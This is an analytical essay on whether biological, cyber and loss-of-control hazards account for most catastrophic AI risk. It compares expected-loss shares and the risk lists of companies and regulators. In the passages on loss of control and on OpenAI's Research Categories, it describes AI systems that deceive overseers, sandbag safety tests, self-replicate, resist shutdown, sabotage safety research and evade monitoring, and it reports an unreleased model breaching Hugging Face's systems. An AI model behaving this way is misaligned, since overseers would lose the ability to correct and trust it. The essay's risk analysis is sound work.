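# Whether biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks dominate catastrophic AI risk

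## The claim that a few domains carry most of the risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm above a stated threshold. Companies, governments and researchers trying to reduce this risk usually start by dividing it into domains, which are classes of hazard that they treat as one unit. The usual short list is biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them.

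The short list has shaped both company policy and law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guards against a "limited number of AI capabilities", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritizes most. The opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced models, list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

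Such lists rest on the claim, called dominance here, that a few domains account for most of the expected loss from AI catastrophes. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If dominance is true, targeted safeguards, which are built for one domain, can achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. A filter on requests about biological weapons is one example. If dominance is false, more of the danger lies in the long tail, the many hazards outside the main domains that are each thought to be small, including some that nobody has named. General resilience, the capacity to withstand or recover from many kinds of harm, would then deserve more of the effort.

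### Three premises

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) makes an unusually explicit case for a short list of domains. Karnofsky looked for "tripwires", AI capabilities so dangerous that a developer should delay a model until costly protections are in place. Each needed a plausible threat model, meaning a stated path from the capability to a specific harm, and very high damage potential, even after allowing for how society would react once the capability appeared. He found that four domains covered nearly all earlier proposals: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes the automation of AI research.

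This argument depends mostly on its allowance for society's reaction. In Karnofsky's example, an AI model that is very good at fraud would cause losses, but banks would respond by spending more on detection (with AI of their own), and the opportunity would shrink before the damage became enormous. Many harms similarly provoke a correction that limits them. The remaining hazards are those where the correction comes too late or is too burdensome, and it is at least reasonable to expect most of the very large losses to come from them.

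Put at its strongest, then, the case for targeted safeguards rests on three premises:

1. Most of the expected loss sits in a few domains.
2. Specialists can name those domains in advance.
3. Safeguards aimed at those domains substantially reduce the loss.

None of these follows from the others, and any one can fail while the other two hold. Losses may simply be spread out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts who, under current trajectories, gave 18 of 24 AI risk domains at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the outcomes were of similar size, no three of those domains could hold most of the loss. (They may well not be of similar size, and a probability without a size cannot settle the matter either way.)

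Losses could also be concentrated in a domain that no one has listed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that AI could help create dangerous technology "we cannot presently imagine". Policymakers could then be right that a few domains dominate and still protect against the wrong ones.

Even if everyone knows where the danger lies, there may be no good way to reduce it. Karnofsky notes that users could jailbreak the commercial models of 2024 (talk them out of their restrictions), and that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from determined thieves could prove very hard. This is a problem for the whole approach, because one of Karnofsky's criteria is that a tripwire should concern a risk that only challenging measures can reduce, since easy fixes need no advance commitment. A list drawn up this way therefore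 consists of the risks for which effective safeguards are hardest to promise.

Two more of the criteria are that evaluators could in principle test for the capability and that it might arrive fairly soon. Neither concerns the size of the harm, though both make sense for a company deciding what to measure next year. Because a hazard can be left off a list for being distant or hard to test for, its absence is weak evidence that the harm would be small.

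### Working out a domain's share

Dominance is a statement about shares, so it needs a formula. Let pᵢ be the probability of a catastrophe in domain i over some period, and Lᵢ the size of the loss if it happens. The domain's share of expected loss is

share of domain i = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every domain, including the unlisted ones. Here is a small example with invented figures.

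| Domain | Chance over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Biological weapons | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 | 62% |
| Loss of control | 0.005% | 1 billion | 50,000 | 31% |
| All other hazards | 5% | 200,000 | 10,000 | 6% |

On these numbers, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks account for about 94% of the expected loss, so they do dominate as a group. Cyberattack is by far the most likely catastrophe in the table, but it contributes almost nothing to that share.

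The shares are also sensitive to the probabilities chosen. If the estimated chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, its expected deaths rise from 50,000 to 200,000. Its share then rises to 64%, and that of biological weapons falls to 32%. Researchers cannot use historical records to choose between those two probabilities, because no such catastrophe has happened, so they rely on judgment. They use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgments from specialists, or they ask superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The rarest and largest events count most in the formula, and judgments about them are the hardest to check.

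The expected loss a safeguard prevents depends on both the risk's share of the total and how much the safeguard reduces that risk. A filter that halved the biological risk in the table would remove about 31% of all expected loss. If it cut that risk by only 5%, it would remove about 3%, the same as halving all the risk in the bottom row.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In the table, the leading domain depends on the death threshold. Cyberattack is the most likely to kill more than 50 people, at 10%, while biological weapons are the most likely to kill more than a million, at 1%. Some forecasters set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, and only loss of control remains at that level. The leading domain still depends on the threshold when measured by expected deaths instead of probability, with biology leading at the two lower thresholds and dropping out at the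 highest.

Real definitions of catastrophe differ by as much as these. OpenAI alone uses two. Its 2025 policy sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. The MIT experts answered questions about a much higher threshold, which Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale intangible harm. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets an even higher threshold for deaths. For comparison, the 2017 NotPetya malware attack did $10 billion of damage, according to an estimate that Karnofsky cites.

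| Source | Threshold | Would $10 billion of damage clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| State of California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Yes |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Yes |
| Karnofsky | A substantial chance of more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion | Borderline |
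| OpenAI, 2025 policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| MIT study, as Axios reports it | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | No |
| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | No |

A cyberattack as bad as the worst on record would count as a catastrophe under California's threshold but fall an order of magnitude short of MIT's. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, with millions dead and trillions of dollars lost, meets every threshold in the table. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about cyberattacks but disagree about whether they belong among the catastrophic risks, because they use different thresholds.

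How a definition of catastrophe weighs deaths against financial losses also matters. MIT's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but its threshold for financial losses is only 100 times California's. MIT's definition therefore gives domains that mostly destroy wealth, such as cyberattack, more weight relative to those that mostly kill.

California's definition also limits catastrophic risk to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If many ordinary trading systems together set off a financial collapse, it would not count, however great the damage. The listed domains therefore contain all of the catastrophic risk by definition.

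### Heavy tails do not pick out domains

People often defend the claim that a few domains carry most of the risk by saying that catastrophic losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total loss. A heavy tail describes how losses are spread across events, which doesn't show that the risk is concentrated in a few domains. The two ideas are easy to confuse because in both, a small number of things account for much of the total.

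The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. The chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest size in the data and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the events larger than x account for a fraction (m/x)^(α−1) of the total loss. The largest fraction q of events consists of those beyond the point where (m/x)^α equals q, and substituting one expression into the other gives

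share of loss from the largest fraction q of events = q^((α−1)/α)

The physicist Mark Newman derives the formula for the share of total loss carried by the largest fraction q of events in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, where his exponent is one higher than the tail exponent used here. At a tail exponent of 1.1, the largest 1% of events (q = 0.01) carry about 66% of the loss, and at an exponent of 2 they carry 10%. At 1 or below, the formula breaks down because the average is infinite, and almost all of the loss comes from the extreme events.

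Epidemics seem to belong at that extreme. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19, that each killed an estimated 1,000 people or more. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu together account for about 74% of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.6, which would imply an infinite average. But no disease can kill more people than are alive. After correcting for that limit, they got a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The estimate changed little when they randomly varied every death toll by up to 20%, or when they dropped as many as seven epidemics.

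The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the shape of the curve. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it explained them at least as well as the power law. The power law did equally well only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The disagreement matters for forecasting the next pandemic but matters little here, because with Corral's fitted values the largest 1% of epidemics would still cause nearly nine tenths of all deaths.

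All 72 of those epidemics belong to a single domain, however, so the data cannot show how losses divide between disease and other causes. They are also evidence against predicting the source of the next disaster from the last, because the distribution of deaths was heavy-tailed throughout but different pathogens caused the deadliest epidemics. The two deadliest before 1900 were both plague. Among epidemics that began after 1900, influenza and HIV/AIDS caused about 98% of the deaths in the data, and nobody identified HIV until the 1980s.

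Losses can be concentrated in a few events without being concentrated in a few domains. If twenty domains produced events at the same rate, with sizes drawn from the same Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1% of events would account for about 66% of the loss. Each domain's expected share would still be 5%, so a policy aimed at any three would cover 15% of the expected loss. After a century, people would probably see that one or two domains had caused most of the damage and conclude that those had been the dangerous ones all along. Road accidents are the opposite case. Their losses all fall in one domain, but Cirillo and Taleb class them as thin-tailed, so no single crash adds much to the total.

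Heavy tails support dominance if some domains have heavier tails than others. With a tail exponent of 1.1, about one event in 2,000 is more than a thousand times the minimum size, compared with one in a million for an exponent of 2. A domain with an exponent of 1.1 would therefore produce nearly all the events that large, even if smaller incidents were equally common in every domain. Supporting the claim requires a reason to think that a few particular domains have much heavier tails than the rest.

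### Why biology, cyberattack and loss of control

Biology is counted among these domains because pathogens reproduce. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a chemical agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, but the harm was limited to the people the poison reached. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading from person to person. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single attack could spread across the world before anyone mounted an effective defence. They note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its sequencing. OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because of this difference in potential severity. The worry about AI is uplift, which is how much a system improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools available without it. Hendrycks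 and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to make new pathogens, and fear that AI assistants could greatly multiply that number. Senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta share this concern and signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons in June 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The great epidemics of the past are much better evidence of how large such an event could be than of how likely it is, because they were natural and provide little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

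Millions of machines run the same software, so an attack that exploits a flaw in one can be repeated on the others with little effort. NotPetya did its $10 billion of damage largely with two ready-made attack tools. An AI model might find such flaws faster than defenders could repair them. But shared software also helps defenders, because one patch can protect every machine that installs it, and they can use the same model to find flaws and fix them. Karnofsky acknowledges that the case for very high damage is "probably not as strong" for cyberattacks as for other risks on the list, that many years pass without a major attack, and that the general trend in damages up to 2024 appeared to be downward.

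With loss of control, the source of the harm can adapt. Unlike a pathogen, a capable AI system working against its overseers could read their plans for containing it and might change its behaviour in response. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how such a system might deceive its overseers by appearing to be under control. In the highest of the three tiers that OpenAI uses for this domain, a model can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures", while monitoring can no longer reliably detect evasion. Fraud dropped off the list because losses provoke a response that limits them. An opponent that anticipates the response removes that limit, which is why some people put no upper bound on the harm from loss of control short of extinction. This domain also has the least to measure. There are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a tail exponent, and OpenAI describes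 its tiers as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

All three mechanisms are good reasons to expect a heavier tail than fraud has. However, none of them provides a numerical estimate, and they do not rule out comparable mechanisms in other domains.

### Overlapping domains

Many catastrophes would belong to more than one domain, but the share formula works only if each belongs to exactly one. For example, a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Whether that counts as a loss-of-control catastrophe or as a biological or cyber one depends on whether events are sorted by cause or by weapon.

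The choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier table, biological weapons account for 100,000 expected deaths and loss of control for 50,000. Suppose that two fifths of the biological figure comes from pathogens that a misaligned system would release on its own initiative. Sorting by cause moves those 40,000 expected deaths to loss of control, which then has 90,000 to biology's 60,000, while the combined total stays at 150,000.

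Published schemes place the same conduct in different domains. California law groups extortion and theft by an unsupervised AI system with cyberattack, while an OpenAI document meant to comply with that law puts them under loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by cause, so they classify deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent as malicious use and reserve "rogue AI" for systems that escape control by themselves. A capability in one domain can also enable harm in another. OpenAI notes that a model able to break through its technical restraints could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

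Moving losses among the three usual domains does not change their combined share, so most of this does not weaken the claim that they dominate. Classifying losses by an earlier cause can weaken it. Two of the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use are competitive races and failures inside organizations. If a company under pressure from rivals releases a model without proper tests and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably attribute the deaths to the race. Classifying enough catastrophes this way would shrink biology's share and weaken the apparent case for concentrating on it. Chin, who reviewed many such schemes, calls the categorization of these risks "fairly subjective". Chin's own six risks include weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because leading laboratories already test for them. The other three are gradual loss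 of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

How one sorts the causes also affects which safeguards look worthwhile. A filter on users' questions about pathogens may stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about a misaligned system that already has the knowledge. Screening synthetic DNA orders could hinder both.

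## The lists of risks in company policies, laws and scientific reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the easiest of these documents to examine because OpenAI publishes the test that a hazard must pass to be listed. The company uses the framework to decide when a model needs extra protection before release, or even before further training. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI presents its premise about a limited number of dangerous capabilities as a belief and doesn't estimate how much of the total risk they account for. The company set a high threshold for severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars) so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

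### OpenAI's five criteria

A capability becomes a Tracked Category, the kind that OpenAI watches most closely, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the threshold for severe harm.
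4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools like those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Only the third criterion concerns the size of the harm, and it requires only a plausible scenario that reaches the threshold. The first sets a low standard for probability because it requires a path to harm but no estimate of how likely that path is. A hazard can therefore meet all five criteria before anyone has estimated its share of the expected loss.

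The three capabilities that passed are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a risk of severe harm with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

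AI self-improvement fits the criteria least well, because faster research doesn't itself kill anyone. Its Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, which could mean a model that does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI argues that such an acceleration could happen too fast for it to oversee or keep control of the system, and that the consequences are hard to predict. The concern is sensible, but OpenAI accepted the category even though the path from the capability to thousands of deaths is much vaguer than it is for a pathogen.

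### A pathogen and an election

Suppose someone with basic technical training uses a model to make a known pathogen. The causal path is clear, and OpenAI tests models on the five stages of the work, which are developing the idea and then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. The harm could be severe, and OpenAI refers to millions of deaths for a new agent as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class. Whether the threat is net new depends on how much the model adds to the tools available in 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's High threshold. An outbreak is also hard to undo, with "few available societal safeguards" against a novel agent. Measurability is the weakest of the five criteria here because many of the tests check knowledge and troubleshooting, and a person who has been told what to do may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI therefore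 allows for laboratory studies as a further check.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, which could include using AI to swing a national election. Version 2 dropped it because, according to OpenAI, it doesn't fit the criteria, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones it fails. Swinging an election with AI probably meets the first criterion. Propaganda is old, but holding millions of individual conversations at almost no cost would arguably be net new. The risk is difficult but not impossible to measure, because an evaluator can test whether a model shifts the opinions of experimental subjects, though not whether it would change the result of an election.

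The election case does badly on the other two. Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election is none of these, however bad the government that follows, unless someone can trace a war or an economic collapse back to it. The harm also tends to build up slowly, which gives voters, courts and journalists some time to respond. (They may not respond, and an elected government that then abolishes elections is hard to remedy.)

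OpenAI's explanation is that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it points to its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company handles persuasion by other means, including restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. Persuasion therefore still has safeguards, but OpenAI no longer has a rule against deploying a model above a set level of persuasive capability before those safeguards are good enough.

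### The waiting list

Version 2 also has a second list, the Research Categories. These are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, which is carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, which is performing differently in a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
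- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four all belong to loss of control. OpenAI used to track a single category called model autonomy, and in 2025 it split this into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It kept tracking only self-improvement, because the threat models for the other two were not "sufficiently mature". Most of the feared loss-of-control risks are therefore on the list of risks that OpenAI may track later, even though the company treats loss of control as one of its central concerns. The framework still sets some requirements for risks on that list. For instance, if a model reaches the High threshold in any tracked area, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment.

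OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the waiting list for two reasons. The first is that building a bomb requires fissile material, specialized equipment and classified expertise, none of which a chatbot can provide. The second is that OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Only the first is a good reason to think that AI adds little to the danger, because the limit on OpenAI's research would be the same even if AI added a great deal.

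### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but gave no new categories or criteria.

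OpenAI had not published a third version of its framework by late November, so the 2025 list and its five criteria remained its published position. In September the company was still judging Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical, and there is no new framework among the posts dated 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* page.

The company's practice did change. Under Version 2, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company had expected to revise the text before any model reached that threshold. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while some work on Astra continued under the strictest security rules. OpenAI had isolated the computers that run code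 written by models, extended its alignment training, and widened its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

None of these measures is specific to cyberattack. A monitor for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards is useful whatever else the model might do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also organizes the company's protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release, rather than by hazard. The company used a test built for one domain to decide when to act, but much of its response was general.

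### Anthropic's four threat models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, covers four threats:

- chemical or biological weapons of known kinds, made by people with basic technical training
- novel chemical or biological weapons, made by well-resourced teams, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as inside AI companies
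- automated research that moves fast enough to threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

Critics dispute the list's omission of cyberattacks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is a higher threshold than OpenAI's, though Anthropic doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

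Anthropic keeps the list short mainly to keep the policy focused, and doesn't want it to grow until it covers every legal obligation. Other harms fall under its usage rules and its research on social effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series that the policy requires every three to six months, also examines "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In February 2026 it rated all four risks as low or very low for the company's own models. Novel weapons got the highest rating, and the report is most explicit about uncertainty there.

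On sabotage, Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI's criteria to an argument about expected loss. A model that tampers with safety research might not hurt anyone directly, but it could make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic reasons that if models raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. To use invented numbers, if sabotage raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, it would add half the original expected loss. This assumes that the sabotage happens. If the chance of sabotage were only one in ten, the added expected loss would be a twentieth of the original, so the argument also needs an estimate of that chance. Anthropic discusses it in words, calling the impact at least plausible once models are about as capable as its own research scientists.

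Some of Anthropic's other reasons do not concern size. The company says that working on sabotage now will give it early experience with problems it expects to face later. Its policy lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where automated research could be dangerous, but Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. It says models are probably strongest in that field, which is also "more tractable to assess". It also argues that automated AI research could bring on all the other listed threats very quickly, which does concern size. But these tests are not designed to detect rapid automation of weapons research that happens in some other way.

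### Google DeepMind and manipulation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without added protections could contribute to severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the company takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

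Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Both companies described their changes in similar terms. OpenAI wrote of "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance". The evidence on manipulation probably did not change enough between April and September to explain the difference. More likely, the companies had different views about what counts as severe and what a developer should be responsible for.

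### What the laws and the scientists list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. Of the five rulebooks discussed here, only this one makes searching for unlisted hazards a legal duty. OpenAI's 2023 framework included looking separately for "unknown unknowns", but in the 2025 version the company promises only to review its categories periodically or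 when it learns something significant.

By contrast, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk with a low threshold and a closed list of causes that does not include manipulation. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition seems to exclude an attack that does $10 billion of damage if a criminal directs the AI system step by step.

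The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes the science for policymakers and sets no threshold of harm. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes influence campaigns, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and crimes such as fraud with faked voices. Malfunctions are ordinary unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks are effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The report reviews the evidence on each risk but does not try to estimate each one's share of the expected loss, so its long list is not evidence against the dominance of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, just as OpenAI's short list is not evidence for it.

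| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Yes | Waiting list | Yes | Removed in 2025 | Mostly waiting list | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | No |
| Anthropic, own policy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, as sabotage | Yes | Automated research in other key fields |
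| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Duty to look for them |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | If unsupervised | No | Yes | No | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Crime, unreliability, jobs, human autonomy |

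Chemical and biological weapons are the only hazard with a plain "yes" in every row. Cyberattack appears in six of the seven documents, and manipulation in four. Loss of control appears in all seven, but in such different forms that the companies are not always testing for the same thing.

### Longer lists for regulators

OpenAI appears in the table twice because it has two lists. The Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators, came out in May 2026 and covers manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control as a whole. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic similarly addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its own policy. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, adds cyber offence and nuclear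 and radiological weapons to the threats in that policy.

A company can therefore keep a short list and a long list at once, with the same staff and evidence. The lists differ partly because of the threshold, since more hazards can kill 50 people than can kill thousands. Manipulation, however, is on the longer list because European law counts damage to fundamental rights and to society even when nobody dies. A hazard's presence in a compliance document is therefore only weak evidence that the company considers it a large risk.

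A company can list a hazard without knowing how to measure it. In its legal framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to do this for manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful against manipulation than testing before release.

### How much agreement between the lists is worth

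Nearly every list includes biological weapons, cyberattack and some form of loss of control. There are two problems with reading this as a consensus that these risks are the largest.

First, the criteria select for hazards that a developer can test for and stop. Suppose ten hazards have equal shares of the expected loss, and evaluators have good tests for only four. A company that requires hazards to be measurable can list only those four. If every company listed all four, their lists would be identical and cover 40% of the expected loss. The lists would match because the same four hazards are testable, and they would match just as closely if those hazards made up 90% of the loss, or 5%.

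How measurable a hazard is can also change. OpenAI commits to developing better measurements for its Research Categories, which may lead some of them to become Tracked Categories. Evaluators have good tests for the hazards that somebody has already spent money on. If companies mostly pay for tests of the hazards they already list, the lists will tend to stay the same.

The fifth criterion, that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", is more defensible as a guide to size. Harms that arrive slowly often provoke a response that limits them, as Karnofsky argued about fraud, so excluding them may remove hazards whose losses would have stayed moderate. A slow harm still qualifies if nobody can reverse it, so a gradual loss of political control to AI systems could meet this criterion. It would then probably fail on measurability, because no one has a pre-release model test that closely tracks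 such an outcome.

The second problem is that the organizations behind these lists borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. It also credits METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with first introducing responsible scaling policies. OpenAI considers legal and policy mandates when choosing its categories, while legislators and regulators consult the companies. None of this is improper, but it means that the seven lists are not independent opinions.

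Copying between developers can greatly weaken the evidence from their lists, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a careful developer would list a testable hazard 90% of the time if it were among the largest risks and 60% of the time if it were not. One listing then multiplies the odds that the hazard is among the largest by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Five independent listings multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and raise the probability to 88%. If four of the five developers copied the first, the probability stays at 60%. The real lists lie somewhere between these two cases.

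### The case for the lists

Defenders can fairly reply that the lists are less arbitrary than this suggests. OpenAI bases each Tracked Category on a threat model that an internal group of senior staff reviews and approves. It uses its own research and, where it sees fit, consults academics, independent specialists, the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. If specialists in biology, security and AI work through how a catastrophe could happen and keep arriving at the same few routes, their agreement is surely some evidence for the lists. Anthropic's treatment of sabotage also considers both likelihood and magnitude, though it puts few numbers on them.

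These are reasons to give the listed domains some weight. But they are better evidence that each listed hazard could be severe than that the unlisted ones are small. A specialist in pathogens who confirms a route to a pandemic has not compared that risk with the risk of a financial collapse or a war. Outside review has a similar limit. Anthropic plans to have external reviewers assess its risk reports, and asks them whether the information is sufficient to assess "the identified risks" and whether the reasoning is sound. A reviewer who comments on the overall level of risk could point out a missing hazard, but looking for one isn't among the tasks in the policy.

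The defenders' better argument is that a developer should cover the risks it can affect. Testing models for their effect on international rivalry, for example, may prevent almost none of the harm, however large the risk is. It makes sense for a company to put its strictest rules where its own decisions change the outcome. On this view, the lists are plans for action, so OpenAI can rank biology above persuasion without claiming that persuasion is harmless.

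This argument seems weaker for persuasion, since a developer can affect that risk through how it trains its models and which uses it permits. Including a risk on the list also doesn't guarantee that one company can keep it down. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic has gone further and withdrawn its earlier commitment to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do, because the total risk depends on all developers.

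The argument also applies only to developers. A government can stockpile vaccines, regulate banks and protect elections, so it has no reason to consider only the hazards that a company can detect by testing a model. If legislators adopt a developer's list as their own account of catastrophic risk, they also adopt criteria that the company chose for a narrower purpose.

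## The MIT Delphi study of 24 AI risks

None of these lists quantifies how the hazards compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate 24 hazards on a single scale. In this MIT survey, 18 of the 24 reached a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The survey is probably the best available evidence for doubting that a few domains dominate, but it is weaker than the headline result suggests, mainly because so many kinds of loss could count as a catastrophe.

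### How the experts gave their estimates

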